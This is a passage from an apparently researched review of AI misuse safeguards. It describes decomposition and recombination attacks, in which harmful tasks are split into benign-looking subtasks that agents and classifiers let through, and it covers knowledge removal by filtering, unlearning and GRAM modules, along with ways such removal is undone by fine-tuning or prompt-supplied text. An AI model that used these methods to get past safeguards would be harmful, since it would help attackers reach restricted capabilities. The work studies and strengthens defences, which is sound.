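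GPT-4o split each task into about six subtasks. The agent started each subtask with an empty conversation, so the only record of earlier steps was what it had changed in the company's systems. To check that the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues showed all 1,522 to three safety classifiers, each without the task it came from. Each classifier labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign.

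In the results, a split task counts as refused if the agent declined any one of its pieces, and as completed only if every required change was made:

| Agent | Whole task refused | Split task refused | Whole task completed | Split task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
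| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten whole tasks, and all of them refused far fewer when the tasks were split into pieces. When an agent failed a split task, it had usually made a mistake, such as sending a malformed command. Refusals accounted for at most a third of any agent's failures on split tasks.

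The most capable agents completed fewer split tasks than smaller models in the same families. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5-mini's. Its refusal rate was 11 points higher, which accounts for only part of the difference. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to overthinking, which developers shouldn't count on to last.

DecompBench provides weaker evidence about uplift than BSD does. As a control, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed attempted the whole tasks. It completed none of them, despite never refusing, which confirms that the tasks are hard. But it never attempted the split tasks, whose steps are simpler, so the control can't distinguish the benefit of using a stronger model from the benefit of making the task easier.

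The table allows a rough comparison with what attackers can get for free. GLM-5.3 has public weights, and it completed more split tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An attacker who could run it would have had no reason, on these tasks, to send the pieces to either model. GPT-5-mini would still have given that attacker about 15 points of uplift.

Kothamasu and colleagues also designed their tasks to be easy to divide, which presumably makes the effect larger. They ran three of the agents on 365 tasks from an earlier benchmark, most of which its designers had adapted from single requests. Splitting those tasks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals from 54.5% to 19.5% and raised its completion rate from 31.8% to 44.7%, a substantial change but much smaller than the jump from 0% to 68.1% on DecompBench.

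The DecompBench tasks also involve taking actions rather than obtaining restricted knowledge, and the results accumulate in the company's systems, where its security staff could find them. Someone who collects answers about biology and combines them at home leaves no such evidence.

### Whether stronger models leak more

If recombination draws its value from the strong model's answers, better models should make it more dangerous. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Let R be the probability that k answers from a model, collected in separate sessions, combine into something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability for an ideal model that perfectly reproduces the pattern of answers in the training data. They prove that

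|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2),

where Δ is the model's excess loss, a measure in nats of how far its answers depart on average from that ideal. Larger models generally have a lower excess loss.

Suppose that R* is 0.60 and the attacker needs five pieces. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per answer, the right-hand side is √0.025, or about 0.16, so R must be between 0.44 and 0.76. If a better model cuts the excess loss to 0.001, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65. The theorem doesn't imply that risk always rises with scale, because if the training data hold too little to reconstruct the forbidden result, R* is low and a better model's R will stay close to it.

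The bound probably constrains real chatbots very little. With five pieces, the right-hand side reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, and beyond that the theorem allows any probability. Δ is the excess loss summed over a whole answer, so a 200-token answer would reach that limit with an average excess loss of only 0.002 nats per token. Developers also train chatbots to refuse things that the training data would answer, which deliberately moves them away from the ideal model. The theorem is more useful for explaining why risk might grow than for estimating how much.

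Liao and colleagues tested the mechanism by training small models on the separate facts from 100 how-to instructions while withholding the complete instructions. The larger models assigned the withheld instructions a higher probability. Their advantage over a control that used facts from different instructions also grew with model size.

A further experiment tested recombination on existing chatbots, using 600 harmful goals across 12 subjects. The same open model, with its refusals removed, turned each goal into five neutral questions and combined the answers, while the model answering the questions varied. Four AI judges compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would give more practical help. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, answers from larger models tended to produce more useful results than answers from the smallest model.

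Refusals mattered as well as size. DeepSeek's chatbot did relatively poorly, probably because it refused 11% of the questions outright, more than any other model. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright and partly refused another 19.2%, but its answers were still among the most useful. In a partial refusal, the model declines the stated aim but still gives relevant information, often by explaining what a legitimate version of the activity involves. For example, the bakery's chatbot might decline to reveal the rye recipe but describe what matters in any good rye loaf, which might be enough for a competing baker.

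The judges are the weakest part of this experiment. When they compared GPT-5.2 with the largest Qwen3 model, all four agreed on only 123 of the 600 goals. On a separate scale from 0 to 1, they gave the results from GPT-5.2 an average of 0.98 and those from the smallest Qwen3 model an average of 0.85, even though the smaller model has only 0.6 billion parameters and surely knows far less. The scale rewards specific, convincing answers, so a confident wrong answer can score well.

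Liao and colleagues also didn't report what the combining model could do without any answers, so their results rank the chatbots by how useful their answers were but don't give the uplift from any of them. The trend within each family agrees with BSD, where more and better sub-questions got more out of a strong model, but not with DecompBench, where the newest agents did worse.

### Studies with human novices

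In most of these experiments, a weak language model stands in for the attacker. Brown and colleagues suggest that it can also be a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. Two studies from February 2026 tested human novices.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

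Safeguards seem to have hindered participants very little, since 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information. This doesn't show that they used recombination, because they could switch models whenever one refused, and many of the questions may never have triggered a refusal, just as WMDP's questions rarely did. The models also dated from 2025, before Anthropic widened its biology restrictions with Fable 5. The study was small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 doing the programming tasks.

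The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. These novices could ask openly for whatever they wanted and still didn't get the models' best answers. Someone who had to hide the purpose of each question and combine the answers without help would presumably do worse.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to work with or without language models for eight weeks, on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet, though the group with models got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely,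 but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

The trial can't show whether safeguards hinder novices, because the models' safety classifiers were switched off. Participants therefore had easier access than someone recombining answers from a guarded service, yet they still gained little in finished laboratory work. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models may well do better, but the results of Hong and colleagues are a strong reason not to assume that a 20-point uplift on a quiz means an equal increase in what a novice can make.

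## Removing a domain from the model itself

In Brown and colleagues' experiments, recombination worked because the strong model's answers contained knowledge that the attacker's model lacked. Developers could try to remove that knowledge from the strong model so that neither a jailbreak nor a series of harmless questions can extract it. They can filter the training data, apply unlearning to a finished model, or train the model so that one domain's knowledge collects in a module they can delete.

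### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered data. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 biology documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. More than 90% of the training documents passed this filter. In one version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document.

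The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions in a format that doesn't list the answer options. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. However, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only far enough to answer about half of the multiple-choice WMDP questions correctly, so the filter had a modest amount of expertise to keep out.

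Anthropic has also tried filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that removing text about CBRN weapons cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing. A cut of that size would take a model from 55% on four-option questions, which is 30 points above chance, to about 45%. The models kept their useful abilities, but they evidently also kept a good part of the harmful capability.

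Filtering whole documents is crude, because a page on cell biology may include two sentences about treating a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used a classifier to label each token, then either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model on them or replaced them with blanks. With the blanks, their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology.

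### Unlearning after training

Filtering training data doesn't help with a model that already exists. Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that people use the word for two goals, removing information from a model's weights and suppressing it in the outputs. A method can suppress information without removing it.

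Fine-tuning can reveal whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model or only suppressed it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) used RMU, a leading unlearning method, to suppress biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, the model predicted biology text as well as one that had never undergone unlearning. Models trained on filtered data needed 325 to 350 steps to reach the same level. RMU had probably left the knowledge in the model's weights, and fine-tuning only had to make it accessible again.

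### How GRAM builds a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants versions with and without virology knowledge has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026) describes a way to get both from a single training run. The method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), was developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic.

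Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each restricted domain. The virology blocks in all the layers together make up the virology module, and the rest of the model is the core. A layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are switched on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the activity entering the layer, E₁ is the core's block, and E₂ to E_N are the added blocks. Each m is 1 if the developer has switched its module on and 0 if not.

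The label on each piece of training text determines which parameters training adjusts. On virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token, and training always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the core. On general text, training always adjusts the core, and occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without the modules. Knowledge of virology therefore accumulates mostly in the virology module. After training, the developer deletes that module or sets its m to 0.

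Four modules that can each be kept or removed give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a developer could give vetted users access to more domains than the public. Offering the same choice by filtering training data would require training 16 models.

Anthropic's short account of GRAM describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology. But in the main experiment they were frozen only about half the time, so they learned some virology directly.

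### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure what a model has lost by its loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. They convert it into a compute ratio by comparing the model with a baseline trained in the ordinary way on all the data:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(the model's loss) / L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss)

L is a curve fitted to the baseline's loss during training, and L⁻¹ maps a loss back to the training step at which the baseline reached it. If the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and by step 6,000 predicts virology as well as a GRAM model with the virology module deleted, the GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A developer wants a ratio near 1 in the domains it keeps and as low as possible in the ones it removes.

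A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has lost 40% of its virology. The fitted curve has the form L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α, where s is the training step and A, s₀ and α are constants, so loss falls more and more slowly. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were negligible, a model whose loss was only 5% higher than the baseline's would have a ratio of

1.05^(−10) ≈ 0.61.

The ratio can therefore fall a lot when prediction quality falls only a little. Nobody has worked out how either number relates to how much help an attacker would get.

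### From children's stories to virology

The first experiment used two million short children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters and gave four of the topics, including alien encounters, a module each. They compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards random predictions on unwanted text. These are the average compute ratios:

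| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results almost exactly matched those of filtering, while fine-tuning reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. In one sample story, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small, glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it produced a coherent story about tiny silver robots working in the fields, using topics that had not been removed.

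The stories also show a drawback of isolation. When the core never learned from the four topics, the ratio for removed topics fell to 0.69, but the ratio for topics the developer wanted to keep was only 0.88. When the core always learned from them, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04. A developer who wants a good virology module therefore has a reason to let the core learn from some virology data.

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module again removed its domain about as well as filtering, with little effect on general text. Virology had a ratio of about 0.98 with its module fully on. Filtering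 needed five times as much computing power because each of the five versions compared required training a separate model.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM here. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each domain. GRAM did better when several domains were switched on at once, because the adapters then interfered with one another.

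The fine-tuning test assumed an attacker with about half a million tokens from each removed domain, who could train on them up to 200 times. GRAM and filtering resisted the attack well, but MaxEnt mostly didn't. However, this attacker had very little text. O'Brien and colleagues used more than 500 times as much against their filtered models, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with far more data or computing power could partly restore a domain even to a filtered model.

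The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and its gap below the baseline on the removed domains grew with model size. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at those domains in absolute terms, and the gap grew because the baselines improved faster. The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because the attacker's half a million tokens were smaller relative to their training data. The results at the two largest sizes come from a single run each.

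### When half the labels are missing

GRAM and filtering both need to know which documents belong to a restricted domain, and nobody can label a training set perfectly. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half the labels and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general, so it let through half of the restricted material, and the removed domains had a ratio of 0.85. GRAM trained the core and all the modules on unlabelled text, and its ratio was 0.60. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

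Shilov and colleagues studied this effect with GRAM's predecessor, Selective Gradient Masking. This method reserves some of the model's existing neurons and attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) for one domain, instead of adding new blocks. Text labelled as belonging to the domain changes only the reserved weights, a stricter rule than GRAM's. The model trains on known general text with the reserved weights switched off, and trains normally on unlabelled text. The developer can delete the reserved weights after training, which gives two versions of the model, with and without those weights. GRAM offers a separate choice for each of several domains.

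In one experiment, a model with 64 million parameters learned from stories in English and Spanish, and Shilov and colleagues tried to remove the Spanish. They hid the labels on a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

The labelled Spanish had already made the reserved weights good at Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly changed the same weights. Roland and colleagues think this also explains GRAM's result.

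In both experiments the missing labels were random, but a real classifier's mistakes won't be. It might miss a restricted fact in a veterinary paper because the paper doesn't resemble the labelled examples, and the module might then fail to absorb the fact for the same reason. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question, which another experiment by Shilov and colleagues partly answers. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which assigned each article a single topic. Much biology must have remained in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry. Even so, at the same level of general ability, Selective Gradient Masking left less biology in the model than a filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It required about 5% more training. Restoring the biology took 350 steps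 of fine-tuning, the same as for the stricter filter.

### Where a module's boundary lies

Deleting a module removes only what the model learned there in training, so what gets removed depends on how the developer labels the text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, "virology" meant a collection of virology papers from a research database. Roland and colleagues took Lisp out of the general code, but they don't describe searching for text about viruses in the 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages used to train the core. The core presumably learned a fair amount of virology from those pages, which may be one reason removed domains still had fairly high compute ratios.

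Educational web pages cover questions like the immunology student's about how antibodies recognise viruses. A larger model trained this way might therefore answer that question for any user, even with the virology module deleted.

A developer could label more text as virology, but any boundary is debatable. Rathi and Radford set out to remove medicine and keep biology, but one of their medical tests includes virology questions, which many people would call biology. Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter removed more biology than the looser one, but it also removed much ordinary chemistry and medicine. Any safeguard that works by subject requires a similar choice.

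### What a jailbreak can still reach

A jailbreak that gets a model to answer can't supply facts the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried to raise their filtered models' WMDP scores with worked examples and with an automatically optimised string of text. The models remained less accurate than the unfiltered one, especially when the questions didn't list answer options. A more invasive attack, which altered the models' internal activity, was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed without the options. The researchers suspect it improved the models' guessing.

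Removing a domain from the model itself has an advantage over refusal training and classifiers. If DeepSeek's training data had been well filtered, FAR.AI's jailbreaks would still have gotten answers, but the model would have lacked knowledge of the subject, and the answers might well have been wrong.

But a model can learn to do something that no training document directly describes. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats training as a channel that carries information from documents to weights. If the filter catches every harmful document, the weights Θ contain no information about the set of harmful documents D_H, written I(D_H; Θ) = 0. The weights may still carry information from safe documents that helps with the harmful task.

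The same paper casts some doubt on fine-tuning tests. Its experiments used O'Brien and colleagues' models, with some of an unfiltered model's attention weights rewritten in a form that left its answers unchanged. Under the fine-tuning attack, that model recovered more slowly than a filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. The result applies to particular runs and a particular training budget, but it means that slow recovery alone can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. This matters for GRAM too, because the case that it really removes knowledge relies heavily on such a test.

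### Recombination from neighbouring subjects

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to show what remains after a concept is removed from a model. The model has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big, striped cat is a tiger, and that a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, and removing those as well would leave it unable to recognise house cats and zebras, which are permitted.

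A user who knows roughly what a tiger is can ask about cats and about stripes, then combine the answers. In the notation of *LLM Censorship*, the developer has removed the restricted text w and perhaps the structure S, but the pieces e₁ to eₙ remain and the user supplies S. Removal may hinder novices more than experts, because novices don't know how the pieces fit together and the model can no longer explain it.

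The only direct evidence concerns unlearning. Glukhov and colleagues tried recombined questions on a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had undergone RMU. This is the unlearning method that fine-tuning quickly undid in Shilov and colleagues' test. Recombination worked about as well as it did against the ordinary model, even though RMU's developers designed it to suppress the kind of knowledge that the questions test.

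There are two possible explanations. RMU may have left the restricted knowledge in the weights, where differently worded questions could still reach it. In that case, a filtered model, or a GRAM model with the module deleted, should do better. Alternatively, the useful answers may have come from ordinary biology, chemistry and programming, which RMU is meant to leave alone, and deleting a module would then help little more than RMU did. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly true.

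Isolated facts, such as those that Glukhov and colleagues' attacker couldn't break into smaller questions, should be much easier to remove than other knowledge. If only the removed papers report an experiment's result, questions about neighbouring subjects won't recover it. Cybersecurity is probably harder, because finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding code, an ability no developer wants to remove.

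### Restoring knowledge through the prompt

A user can also restore removed knowledge through the prompt. Language models can learn from text in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. For example, a user can tell the model without knowledge of tigers that a tiger is a big, striped cat, then ask it questions about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". They point out that it works even against perfect removal, because a model that was never trained on a word can still use a definition of it. Their paper is a conceptual argument and includes no experiments.

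O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of Selective Gradient Masking, and there is no apparent reason in GRAM's design to expect a different result.

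The test shows that filtered models can answer questions about a text they are given. This is less alarming than it may sound, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. An attacker who already had the abstract would have gained almost nothing from the model. The test doesn't measure whether a model can reason as an expert would about papers that the attacker couldn't understand, which would give real uplift. The risk is also greater with a model that can search the web, because the attacker then doesn't need to find the papers.

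Filtering worked better when combined with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal activity when the restricted subject comes up. Models with both safeguards resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the abstract. The provider of a closed service can prevent this fine-tuning by not offering it on restricted subjects, but nobody can prevent either step once the weights are public.

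### Models that re-derive or keep learning

Roland and colleagues also presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong, where they discussed whether it will remain useful once models can learn continually and re-derive any missing knowledge. They think it will, and note that the same question applies to filtering. They consider a user who feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology so that it can work out dangerous instructions in the conversation. The developer of a closed model could monitor that material and flag it before the model answers. Processing it all would also take far more computing power than asking a model that already knew the subject.

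The point about monitoring seems right. With an ordinary model, a short question can draw on everything in the weights, and a classifier has only that question and the answer to judge. If the virology module is deleted, the user has to supply the virology in the prompt, and a prompt full of virology papers is easy to detect. Removal and classifiers would then support each other. The argument is weaker against recombination, because a user who spreads the reading over many conversations, or supplies only ordinary textbook chapters, gives the classifier much less to detect. It also doesn't apply to models with public weights.

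The extra effort matters more when the user needs more text. The 40 million tokens of virology in the 800-million-parameter experiment would fill roughly 300 long books, which is a lot to put in a prompt, but someone with a specific goal might need only a few papers.

The reply deliberately covers only text in the prompt, which leaves re-derivation and continual learning largely unanswered. A model that reasons well enough could reconstruct some missing knowledge from general principles, with no suspicious text for a monitor to flag. This would be easier in mathematics or software than in virology, where many facts can only be learned from experiments. A model that keeps learning after release could also absorb the missing domain from its users or the web, storing it in weights outside the developer's modules. The developer would therefore have to keep routing new text for as long as the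 model was in use.

### What nobody has tested

Roland and colleagues evaluated GRAM only by how well models predict text. None of their tests used recombined questions, jailbreaks or knowledge supplied in the prompt. They also didn't train their models to follow instructions, and they don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules.

Researchers could run a simple test of recombination by giving a weak model a set of restricted questions and letting it put sub-questions to a GRAM model, once with the relevant module on and once with it off. If the weak model gained nearly as much with the module off, most of the gain would be coming from the GRAM model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. But the GRAM model has to know enough to be useful, and a model with 5 billion parameters that can only continue a text is a poor candidate.

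Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that putting it into production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

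## The argument that every domain safeguard faces adaptive pressure

Every domain safeguard leaves something open on purpose, because a developer that restricts virology still wants its model to teach biology. Much of the research on recombination suggests that attackers will keep finding ways through whatever is left open. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Restricted knowledge consists of parts, and many of the parts have uses outside the restricted domain.
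2. A safeguard that works by subject has to let those parts through.
3. Users can join the parts somewhere the safeguard doesn't reach.
4. Attempts are cheap, and attackers learn from each one.
5. False refusals limit how far a developer can widen the boundary.

If all five premises are true, some route to the restricted knowledge stays open, and attackers who meet resistance elsewhere turn to it. Palisade Research's *Decomposition*, a short web page, describes splitting up a task as a way around unlearning, detection and prevention, because the parts draw on common knowledge and look like ordinary requests. It gives no measurements. The five premises also differ considerably in how well they hold.

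### Parts that have no harmless use

*Runaway Reaction* (2026), a paper about add-on skills for AI agents, proves that two skills can each be safe alone but unsafe in combination. If the combination is safe, however, each skill is safe alone, because the combination can do anything that either skill can do. The proof treats a skill's possible behaviours as all the ordered sequences of its capabilities. A skill with two capabilities has four such sequences, so checking two such skills separately covers eight. If the skills share no capabilities, their combination has 64 sequences, and the separate checks miss 56 of them.

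Safe parts can therefore make an unsafe whole, but an unsafe whole may also require a part that has almost no harmless use. If every route to the restricted whole requires such a part, that part is a bottleneck, and the developer can block it with little loss of harmless use while the model freely discusses the rest. This is the easy case of the keystone principle that government classifiers use.

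Even where no single piece is a bottleneck, a small set of pieces might be. Suppose a competitor can reconstruct the bakery's rye loaf by learning the flours and either the supplier of the sourdough starter or the acidity of the dough. Customers ask about flours 900 times a month, mostly because of allergies, but about the supplier only twice and about acidity five times. The bakery can block both routes by refusing to discuss flours, which causes 900 false refusals a month, or by refusing to discuss the supplier and the acidity, which causes seven. But the second option fails if there is a third way to make the loaf that the bakery hasn't thought of.

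It is unclear how many dangerous projects have a bottleneck of this kind. On BSD, the set of fifty hard biology questions, GPT-5 refused about half of the sub-questions but still revealed enough to answer many of the original questions, so most of the sub-questions it refused can't have been bottlenecks. But those were quiz questions, and a physical project also requires materials. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends several layers, including screening of precursors. Suppliers that screen orders guard a bottleneck that a chatbot can't bypass by answering questions.

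### Answers that help only honest users

A developer might avoid choosing between giving a piece and withholding it if the model could write an answer that helps an honest user and is useless to an attacker. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, tried this with Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy, but listed likely tactics for a user who claimed to be the target. When they asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person, it suggested keeping notes and talking to a manager, which is harder to misuse but also less informative.

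They then modelled the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An AI gives advice that both can read. They prove that three things can't all be true:

- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out the best defence.
- The AI leaves the attacker unable to work out the best attack in at least one game.
- The AI gives everyone the same advice, because it doesn't know who is asking.

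Someone who knows the best defence can find the best attack by solving a set of linear equations, which is believed to be an easier kind of problem than finding the attack from scratch.

The theorem covers only conflicts in which the attacker's sole aim is to hurt the defender and the attacker is at least as good at calculation. It also rules out only full help. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game in which the AI knows something that neither player does. If it reveals everything, the attacker benefits too, but if it reveals a carefully chosen part, the defender gets the full benefit and the attacker gets none. So the premise that a safeguard has to let the parts through is slightly too strong. It is unclear how often a real question allows such an answer. The immunology student, for example, needs the same facts as anyone who would misuse them.

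### The skill it takes to join the pieces

Anyone can copy answers out of a chatbot and combine them where no filter can interfere, but doing it well requires knowing which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A biological project also takes laboratory skill. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale argues that getting a virus out of genetic material is much harder than it sounds. Experimenters have to work out why a delicate procedure failed and how to fix it, which they can't learn from a textbook alone.

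The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues seemed to confirm this, since novices with language models finished the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation for part of the result in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis. They examined a task that began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer. The trial counted 56 of the 77 people with models as choosing correctly, and 12 people completed the task, which suggests a success rate of 21% at the hands-on step. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the rate could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

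The 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. But the models had often given wrong advice about the choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. Part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a weakness of the models that is now disappearing.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also think that people rely too much on novices' inexperience. They point out that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, running a protocol without missing steps takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Models may already supply some of the judgement needed to diagnose such failures. Hindustan Times reports that on SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, leading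 experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Answering written questions is different from fixing a failed experiment, though, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Someone who recombines answers also gets less of this help than the novices in the trial did. Those novices sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or nearly 900 over the trial's 39 sessions, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. They could state their goal openly. Someone recombining answers would have to disguise hundreds of requests, and a model can't troubleshoot a project well if the user hides its purpose and earlier steps. Lack of skill is therefore a bigger obstacle to recombination than to a jailbreak, after which a novice can explain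 the problem.

An unguarded open model could fill some of the gap, as one did in the experiments that paired a weak model with a strong one. The UK's AI Security Institute expects agents to take on more of this work. Its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can reproduce specialised biology tools from incomplete public descriptions, and the institute expects them to get better at this.

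### What an attempt costs

Suppose a restricted whole requires five pieces, and any one wording of a request has an even chance of getting past the classifier. A user who tries once for each piece gets all five with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the user can try up to five wordings for each piece, the probability rises to

(1 − 0.5⁵)⁵ ≈ 0.85.

This treats the attempts as independent. A real attacker would do better by learning which wordings work, while the developer can't tell from a block whether the person was an attacker. But if the classifier always blocks one essential piece, the probability is zero no matter how many attempts the user makes. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for attackers whose accounts the service can't connect.

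Developers can also make safeguards slower and harder to bypass. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could argue that a model is safe enough without claiming that its safeguards are perfect. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and members of a red team try to get the model to fulfil them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent, then adjusts the curve for measures such as account bans. The developer uses these results to try to show that the expected large-scale harm stays below a set threshold. A safeguard with known flaws can meet that standard if exploiting them takes long enough.

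This method suits jailbreaks better than recombination. Answering a permitted question doesn't fulfil a harmful request, so the red team doesn't count it and the provider has no reason to ban the user. To include recombination, the red team would have to measure how long it takes to complete a restricted project by any means, including the use of permitted answers.

### How far a developer can widen the boundary

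A developer could close most routes by refusing everything near the restricted subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) gives an idea of what is lost when a method suppresses knowledge in a finished model. In tests on an open model with 14 billion parameters, settings that suppressed hazardous biology more strongly also did more damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because the paper's own method, token inoculation, achieved a better balance than existing methods.

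There is also no fixed number of false refusals that a developer will accept. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked partly because users still got answers from a weaker model. But a weaker model can supply many of the same pieces, so this fallback makes a wide boundary easier to tolerate by letting some of the blocked material through. Anthropic began to narrow the boundary within about two months, which suggests that ordinary users do put pressure on developers to reduce false refusals.

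### What the impossibility proofs rule out

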